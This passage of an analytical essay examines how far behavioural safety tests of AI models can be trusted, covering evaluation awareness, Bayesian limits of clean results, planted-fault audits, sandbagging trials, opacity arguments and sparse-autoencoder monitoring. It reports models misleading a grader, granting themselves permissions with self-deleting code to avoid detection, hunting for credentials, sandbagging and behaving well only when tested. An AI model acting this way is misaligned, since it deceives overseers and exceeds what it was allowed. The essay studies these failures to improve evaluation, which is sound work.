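Researchers can avoid the overlap by editing a model's written reasoning, adding or deleting only the statement that this is a test. Results so far conflict. Donnelly and colleagues cite two studies. In one, by Bronson Schoen and others, such edits changed how often models acted covertly. In the other, by Knecht and colleagues, they had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. Researchers can't use these edits to measure the effect of a model recognizing a test without writing that down.

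Test awareness can also accompany worse behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues report that when Sahar Abdelnabi, one of their co-authors, and Ahmed Salem adjusted test awareness in several models, the effect on safety varied in both size and direction. During training, Mythos Preview used macros on a task that forbade them, then defined an unused variable indicating that it had used none. Anthropic's verbalizer described this as a trick to mislead a checker, but the company did not test whether recognising the grader caused the trick. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), prompts suggesting that GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning was being watched lengthened its answers by over 1,000 characters. Accuracy fell by 4 points at one level of reasoning effort and rose by 8 at another, which looks more like noise than an effect.

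A model that recognises a test may therefore behave better than usual or, like Orne's volunteers, do things it would not do elsewhere. An alarming result from an obviously artificial scenario deserves some of the same caution as a reassuring one. More realistic tests would help in both cases, but adding convincing detail may not be enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was.

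### What a clean result is worth

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how often the test would have caught a bad model. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the test, that the model has some bad propensity. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the chance that the test exposes a model that has it, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm on a model that doesn't. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

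If the prior probability that a model is bad is 5%, 50 of 1,000 such models would be bad. Assuming no false alarms, a test that detects 60% of the bad models catches 30 and leaves 20 among the 970 that pass, or about 2%. A test that detects 10% catches five and leaves 45 among the 995 that pass, or about 4.5%.

| Detection rate | Chance that a model which passes is bad |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 5% |
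| 10% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 2.1% |
| 95% | 0.3% |

The 5% is a judgment, and people will disagree about it. They can still agree on how much a clean result should change the odds that the model is bad. If the test has no false alarms, a clean result multiplies those odds by $1-d$, whatever they were before.

Running more tests helps if each test's chance of missing a bad model is independent of the others. Passing ten independent tests that each detect 10% of bad models would lower the probability that a model is bad from 5% to 1.8%. But if a model recognises all ten by the same exam-like format, the last nine may add almost nothing.

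Awareness lowers the detection rate most for models that behave well only when they see signs of a test. Suppose that 40 of the 50 bad models misbehave whether or not they recognise a test, and that the test catches 90% of these. The other ten misbehave only when they see no signs of a test, so it catches none of them. Of the 964 models that pass, 14 are bad, including all ten of the second kind, so a model that passes has about a 1.5% chance of being bad. An evaluator who had measured the detection rate only on the first kind would assume 90% for all 50 and calculate a chance of 0.5%.

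If the detection rate is low enough, reporting no result may be more honest. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

### Planted faults

Evaluators can't tell from clean results alone how often a test detects a fault. Doctors learn how often a scan misses tumours by studying patients whose tumours were confirmed by another method, but AI evaluators have very few models with confirmed bad propensities. They therefore train or instruct a model to have a fault, then ask colleagues or an automated auditor to find it.

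Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview, gives results from several such trials. The last column of the table shows the lowest detection rate that would produce a result at least as good as the one observed 5% of the time.

| Planted fault | Models caught | Lowest plausible detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odd behaviours set by instructions (Claude Sonnet 3.5) | 7 of 10 | 39% |
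| Subtle misalignment from flawed but realistic training (Claude Sonnet 4) | 4 of 4 | 47% |
| Training to undermine Anthropic, without training to hide it (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 3 of 3 | 37% |
| Flaws inserted into code only under particular conditions | 0 of 1 | 0% |

A perfect score on three models is still compatible with a detection rate of 37%. At that rate, an audit that found nothing would lower a 5% prior probability of a fault only to 3.2%. Combining the rows would not help much, because the faults differed in kind and the 14 successes came from the easier ones. In an earlier trial, Anthropic did work hard to hide a fault in a small model, and human investigators found it. The auditors missed the most recent fault because their tests never created the conditions that trigger it. Anthropic considers those conditions plausible in real use, and its separate monitoring system detected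 the behaviour.

Audits can also raise false alarms. In the trial with four Claude Sonnet 4 models, a brief manual review also found concerning behaviour in all four comparison models, though less of it. Anthropic attributes this to how it trained the comparison models. An auditor who suspects every model will catch all the bad ones, but the audit won't show which ones they are.

Finding planted faults mostly shows that a detection method can work. The detection rate would apply to a real model only if the planted faults resembled those that training produces by accident, and nobody knows what accidental faults look like in a model that hides them. Anthropic similarly acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that its own experiments, which suppress a model's awareness of being tested, would reliably expose a model that behaved well only in tests.

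Faults discovered after testing also help estimate how many faults the tests catch. If real use reveals 20 problems and the tests had found five of them, the detection rate for problems of that sort is about 25%. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, Anthropic tested an early version for 24 hours and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. It later found the most concerning behaviour, such as reckless ways around restrictions, by monitoring internal use. Anthropic attributes the miss to the short testing period and the lack of long working sessions in the tests, not to the model's awareness of being tested, but a missed fault lowers the detection rate whatever the reason.

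Anthropic now relies mainly on monitored internal use to guard against evaluation awareness, because a model doing real work is not in a test. This is sensible, though staff rarely put a model in the extreme situations that safety tests are designed to examine.

### Sandbagging

The same reasoning applies to tests of ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) defines sandbagging as a model concealing its true capabilities. A model can give the same wrong answers on a test of dangerous skills because it lacks the skills, because the testers did too little to elicit them, or because it is holding back. One of the three faults that Anthropic's automated auditor missed was a model's putting too little effort into research, which looks much like a lack of ability.

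Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a blind trial to find out whether evaluators could identify models trained to underperform on certain tests. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained this way. The other team had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining activations. It classified one of the five correctly, suspecting all three harmless models and clearing one of the two trained to underperform.

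The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a detection rate from one team of investigators and ten models, including those in a practice round.

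Removing sandbagging may be enough to find out what a model can do. If a little training raises the score, the higher score is the better estimate of ability, whatever caused the lower one. But the training requires correct answers from the same test, since training on other tasks did not work. Deliberately planted underperformance may also be easier to undo than the kind a model develops by itself. Anthropic thought sandbagging was unlikely on its tests of Mythos Preview's ability to carry out secret tasks, but it could not rule it out, partly because it had not done this kind of training for those tests.

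Tests of propensity have no equivalent remedy. A tester can train a model to try harder and then measure what it can do, but training it to behave well would change the tendency the test is supposed to measure.

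## What is lost when the internal structure cannot be read

Nobody can yet reliably read a model's tendencies from its weights, so testers have to wait for the model to display them. When a model passes a test, they cannot reliably tell from its weights whether it is harmless or only recognised the test. Some sceptics conclude that no amount of behavioural testing can support a prediction about conditions outside the tests.

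### What makes a process opaque

The usual definition of opacity comes from Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know every element of it that is relevant to knowledge of the result. If $E$ is the set of relevant elements and $K_{X,t}$ is what person $X$ knows at time $t$, the process is opaque when

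$$E \not\subseteq K_{X,t}$$

It is *essentially* opaque if $X$, by her nature, can never know all of $E$. Learning more can therefore end ordinary opacity but not essential opacity.

Language models are essentially opaque to people at the level of single operations. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A person doing one of these every second would need more than 6,000 years to produce that token.

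But probably no one needs to know each multiplication. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that Humphreys leaves it unclear which elements are relevant. If they are large stages of the calculation, a scientist may be able to know them all, and then the process is not opaque. If they are single additions, there are too many to know, but most of them hardly seem relevant. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

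This definition suits language models better. A model's arithmetic can be checked by repeating it on another computer. But researchers mostly lack a description, more detailed than the input and output text and less detailed than the list of multiplications, that would explain why a model refused one request and granted another.

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes the opacity of a model's internal structure from deliberate secrecy and from a lack of technical training. Publishing the model's weights and teaching people to program would not remove this opacity, because the people who built the model have both the weights and the training and still can't explain most of its behaviour. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not come from any limitation of the people studying the system. If he is right, better-trained researchers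 would not remove all of it.

A system can be complex and still be understood. An airliner has millions of parts and no engineer knows them all, but for each part some engineer can explain what it does and what would happen if it failed. Nobody can do this for most parameters in even a fairly small language model.

Randomness is a different problem from unreadable internal structure. People can't predict a single throw of a die, but they understand dice well enough to calculate the odds. A tester can make a language model repeat the same answer by fixing the random numbers it uses to choose tokens, but this doesn't make the answer easier to explain.

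### Sullivan's weak link

Opacity may matter less than it seems. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists can use an opaque model to understand the world. When they can't, she says, it is usually because they lack evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to explain, a problem she calls *link uncertainty*.

Her simplest example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of coin lie on a chequerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. This repeats until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, although the rule doesn't require any coin to have a majority of neighbours of its own kind.

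Anyone can follow these rules, but at first the model showed only how segregation *could* arise. To explain real cities with it, researchers needed evidence about real people's preferences, and many years later they gathered some. Knowing the exact path of every coin would not have helped. According to Sullivan, it would not matter even if the computer chose at random which coin to move next.

Sullivan extends this to Deep Patient, a neural network trained on the records of over 700,000 hospital patients to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. It predicted them better than rival methods, but one of its developers admitted they did not know how it worked. Sullivan accepts that doctors can't use it to explain why a particular patient fell ill. She attributes this to a lack of evidence that the network relies on real causes of disease rather than stand-ins for them, such as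 the snow in the background that an image classifier uses to tell wolves from dogs.

Her critics reply that the comparison with simpler programs is misleading. A climate scientist can ignore how a computer calculates factorials because she knows what a factorial is, but there is no comparably short description of what a trained network calculates. The snow example also supports both sides, since researchers can discover such a shortcut by mapping which parts of a picture affect the answer, which is already a partial look inside. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen 2026) continues the debate and considers machine-learning models as phenomenological models, the philosophers' term for models that describe a pattern without giving its underlying cause.

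Even if Sullivan is right about science in general, her defence of opaque models doesn't carry over to explanations of why a language model deceives or refuses. A doctor uses a network as a tool for studying disease, but an AI evaluator is studying the network, and Sullivan grants that a black box can prevent people from understanding how the model itself works.

Her idea of a link is still useful for evaluation because a test is a kind of model, standing in for the situations a system will meet after release. Evaluators need evidence that behaviour in the test matches behaviour in those situations. They can collect some of this evidence without looking inside the system, as OpenAI did when it compared simulated conversations with real ones, but only for behaviour that someone can observe after release often enough to count.

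### The argument from opacity

The doubters' case can be set out in four steps:

1. To predict behaviour beyond the tested conditions, one needs either a law known to hold there or knowledge of the mechanism.
2. Nobody has established such a law for the behaviour in question, such as whether a model will sabotage its developer's work.
3. Nobody can read the mechanism.
4. So predictions of that behaviour beyond the tested conditions are unwarranted.

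The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The argument is interesting only if "beyond the tested conditions" means conditions that differ from the tests in a way that could matter, such as higher stakes, new tools or the absence of any sign of a test. A new conversation from the same source as the test conversations is also untested, but ordinary sampling statistics apply to it.

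The philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle in 1955 that shows why past results alone can't settle such cases. An emerald is *grue* if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it by then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for an emerald dug up in 2031.

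The same thing happens with numbers. The formulas $y=x$ and $y=x+(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ give identical results when $x$ is 1, 2 or 3. When $x$ is 4, the first gives 4 and the second gives 10.

Here are two rules that a language model might follow:

| | Shows signs of a test | Shows no signs of a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule A | No sabotage | No sabotage |
| Rule B | No sabotage | Sabotage |

If every test shows signs of being a test, clean results are certain under both rules, so even a thousand of them can't help an evaluator choose between the rules. The clean results from UK AISI's sabotage scenarios have this weakness to the extent that the models recognised the scenarios as tests.

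Goodman argued that which rule is simpler depends on the vocabulary, so simplicity alone is not a reason to prefer Rule A. Suppose *bleen* means blue if first examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if first examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise", and would think *our* word was the odd one with a date in it. For a language model, the relevant vocabulary is whatever its training made easy to represent, and nobody knows much about that.

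Goodman thought that people are entitled to project "green" because it is *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it successfully in many past predictions. "Honest" is entrenched as a description of people. An employer can trust a colleague with a good record without scanning his brain because she is relying on long experience of human beings, who are built alike. She also knows that some people behave well only when watched. People have only a few years of experience with language models, and developers keep changing how they train them.

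As Reynolds notes, other philosophers put more weight than Goodman did on background theory and causes. Chemists can rule out grue emeralds because they know that small amounts of chromium or vanadium make the stones green, regardless of when they are examined. This is the intuition behind the argument from opacity. Rule B is also a more serious rival than grue, because training that reinforces whatever graders reward could plausibly produce it.

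Goodman's puzzle proves less than a sceptic might want, though, because it also applies to mechanisms. Someone could propose that chromium turns emeralds green only until 2030. Reading a mechanism allows a safer prediction, but a prediction is still needed. For a language model, that prediction is very safe because a saved copy of the weights will perform the same operations next year as it does today.

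### What medicines relied on

The first premise is too strong. American regulators approved lithium to treat mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, but how they cause unconsciousness is still not settled. Doctors can nevertheless usually predict how these drugs will affect patients who were not in any trial.

Voudouris and colleagues similarly claim that measuring an AI system's disposition is logically independent of mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts.

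Reynolds lists four common ways to support extending a result to new cases. An evaluator can sample the new cases, vary the features that might change the result, use background knowledge about which differences matter, or repeat the study at new sites and with new systems. Only the use of background knowledge has to involve anything like a mechanism.

So predictions can be sound without a law or a mechanism. But the successes with medicines relied on circumstances that AI evaluators only partly share:

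| | Medicines | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability of the object | Every tablet contains the same molecule | A saved version stays the same, but developers keep replacing versions |
| Limits on extrapolation | The label restricts doses and patients | Users can type almost anything, and agents meet situations that nobody listed |
| Response to being tested | A tablet can't distinguish a trial from a prescription | A model may recognise a test and behave differently |

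Doctors could cause serious harm when they ignored the limits. From 1957, companies sold thalidomide as a safe sedative, and doctors gave it to pregnant women although nobody had properly tested it in pregnancy. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. The drug and its sedative effect were the same as before, but doctors had applied a result about one group of patients to another.

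Medical researchers also have some trouble with subjects who react to being in a trial. Patients may feel better because they believe they are being treated, so researchers give some of them a placebo and tell nobody who got it. This works because the two groups have nearly identical experiences. An AI evaluator would have to make a test indistinguishable from real use, which is feasible for an ordinary conversation but much harder for a scenario in which the model could take over a company's servers.

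The first premise would be better if it allowed a third source of justification, namely a representative sample of the conditions in question, taken from a system that stays the same and does not react to the test. A company can meet this standard if it freezes a model and wants to know how often the model makes mistakes in tax forms. It can't easily meet it for rare and dangerous conduct in a model that may recognise the test.

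### Whether a law could take the place of a mechanism

The second premise is hard to deny for this kind of conduct. Developers can forecast training loss fairly well, but they have no comparable rule for predicting when a model will deceive someone. Voudouris and colleagues admit that the theory is missing. Their comparison with early thermometry gives some hope, though investigators took decades to agree on what a thermometer measured.

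In the meantime, evaluators would extrapolate from safe conditions, as engineers do with materials. Engineers can do this because others have already broken many samples of the same alloy and learned how its behaviour in the safe range relates to its breaking point. Evaluators have no comparable set of language models that have been pushed to catastrophic misconduct.

A smooth trend is also weak evidence against a sudden change. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8% of cases as the pressure on it rises in equal steps. Extending the trend gives 1.6% at the next step. If the model follows something like Rule B, the rate might instead jump as soon as the signs of a test disappear, with no warning in the four measurements. To find out whether the model has such a switch, an evaluator would have to create the conditions that trigger it or find it inside the model.

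### What researchers can already read

"Nobody can read the mechanism" was close to true a few years ago. By 2026 it was an exaggeration, as Anthropic's study of early versions of Claude Mythos Preview shows. One of its main tools was a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activations into simpler pieces. A typical one works like this:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer. Each recording is a long list of numbers, $x$.
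2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each list as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, $x \approx \sum_i f_i v_i$. The weights $f_i$ are zero or positive, and the patterns $v_i$ are called features.
3. The training minimises

$$\Big\|x-\sum_i f_i v_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, so only a few are active for any one token.

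4. Researchers read the passages in which a feature is most active and name it after what they have in common.
5. They add or subtract the feature's pattern while the model runs, which is called steering, and see whether its behaviour changes.

Anthropic trained its autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then chose features related to deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts. It periodically sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged any in which one of these features reached the top 1% of its usual range. An automated system sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the most worrying ones.

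Reading a model's internal features can reveal a problem that the task's result does not show. In one training exercise, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool for deleting. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. While it considered this, a feature that Anthropic calls "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones, and that this could spread to other tasks. Anthropic does not report whether a careful reader of the transcripts would also have caught the problem.

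Internal evidence can also cast doubt on an innocent explanation. In another episode, an early version of the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, using code that disabled itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model wrote that this would keep later file comparisons clean, which was technically plausible. But as it ran the clean-up, features related to strategic manipulation became active, and the tool that turns activations into English produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". The model had also called its plan "sneaky", so a person reading only the transcript would still have had some warning.

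In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only converse with the model failed. This is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but weaker evidence that interpretability is useful, because searching the training data also helped.

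The most interesting result for prediction concerns destructive actions, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep. Anthropic took real coding sessions, cut them off just before such an action, and steered the model as it continued. Adding patterns for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Patterns for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. In sessions without steering, the positive patterns were also more active on average before destructive actions than before harmless ones.

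The activations therefore carried some information about what the model would do next, in a direction few people would have guessed. But these are average differences, and Anthropic does not say how many destructive actions a monitor could have predicted from them, or whether such a monitor would have done better than one that only read the conversation.

Anthropic also reports that some misconduct, especially cheating on tasks and doing more than the user asked, became more common during the later stages of training. Its researchers mostly failed to trace this to changes in particular features, partly because the same feature affected behaviour differently at different stages. In some cases they learned more by searching the training data for key phrases. This matters for prediction because a developer usually wants to know about the next version of a model, and a feature studied carefully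 in one version may not have the same effect in another.

The third premise should therefore be that researchers can read parts of the mechanism, mostly in versions they have already studied. As Freiesleben points out, the mechanisms they have identified are mainly for narrow behaviors. These findings still support some predictions. If a developer learns through steering that a certain pattern makes a model more destructive, they have reason to expect trouble in new situations that activate that pattern.

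To show that a model's good conduct doesn't depend on signs of a test, a researcher would have to rule out that dependence in every part of the network. An autoencoder trained on one layer is not enough, because it omits the other layers and whatever its features fail to reconstruct. Finding a suspicious mechanism can be decisive, but failing to find one shows little until researchers know how often their tools miss mechanisms of that kind.

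Steering offers a more direct way to separate the two rules. If researchers suppress a model's recognition of tests, a model following Rule A should behave as before, while one following Rule B should commit sabotage. When Anthropic tried this kind of steering on an early version of Mythos Preview, it found only limited effects on deception and power-seeking. This is evidence against a simple Rule B in the situations tested, provided the steering did suppress the model's recognition of tests.

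### Internal measures need validation too

That proviso raises the same problem as benchmark names. Researchers name a feature after the passages that activate it most, as a statistician names a factor after the tests that load on it. The name is a hypothesis about what the feature represents.

A feature that measures guilt should be active when the model represents *its own* action as wrong, and much less active when the word "guilt" appears in a novel. Anthropic had to remove groups of transcripts in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. These are failures of discriminant validity, and the automated sorting that corrects them also makes errors.

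The flagging rule also needs careful interpretation. A threshold at the top 1% flags about one ordinary transcript in 100 for each feature, whether or not anything is wrong. If a developer monitored 50 features and they behaved independently, the share of ordinary transcripts with at least one flag would be

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%$$

The later filters and the people reading the transcripts would then do almost all the work of separating real faults from false alarms. The published examples can show that the method sometimes finds something, but not how often.

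Steering provides evidence that psychologists can rarely get, because it tests whether a feature affects behaviour. It comes close to meeting Borsboom's standard that differences in an attribute must cause differences in the measurement. But the results can be confusing. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Weakening the feature made the model less likely to search, as expected. Strengthening it also made the search less likely, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe.

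Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. At a low level it may bring the action to mind, and at a high level it may trigger a refusal. In support, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion patterns most similar to the feature are all negative, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". However, the similarity is small, with a cosine of 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Any one of these patterns therefore accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. The suggestion is still reasonable. If it is right, a monitor that treated a high reading only as a sign of danger could raise the alarm when the model was about to refuse.

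The English descriptions have a different weakness. Anthropic warns that the tool that produces them may confabulate details that are not in the activations. Anthropic treats a concept as well supported if the tool mentions it consistently, especially across several tokens. Consistency suggests reliability, but a tool can also repeat the same mistake. For example, a language model trained to describe activations might often mention tests because dramatic scenarios in its training text tend to be tests. This is one reason to be careful with the estimate that 29% of audit conversations contained unstated awareness of being tested.

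Agreement between tools that work in different ways would be more convincing. So would a trial in which researchers plant known rules in some models and ask people who don't know which models have them to find the rules from the activations. One of the rules could depend on signs that the model is being tested. The attempt to predict when a model would add a section sign to its answers was a small trial of this kind, and none of the methods predicted the sign reliably. More such trials, with rules closer to the ones that worry developers, would measure how often internal tools miss a rule or raise a false alarm. Behavioural tests of misconduct mostly lack such error rates.
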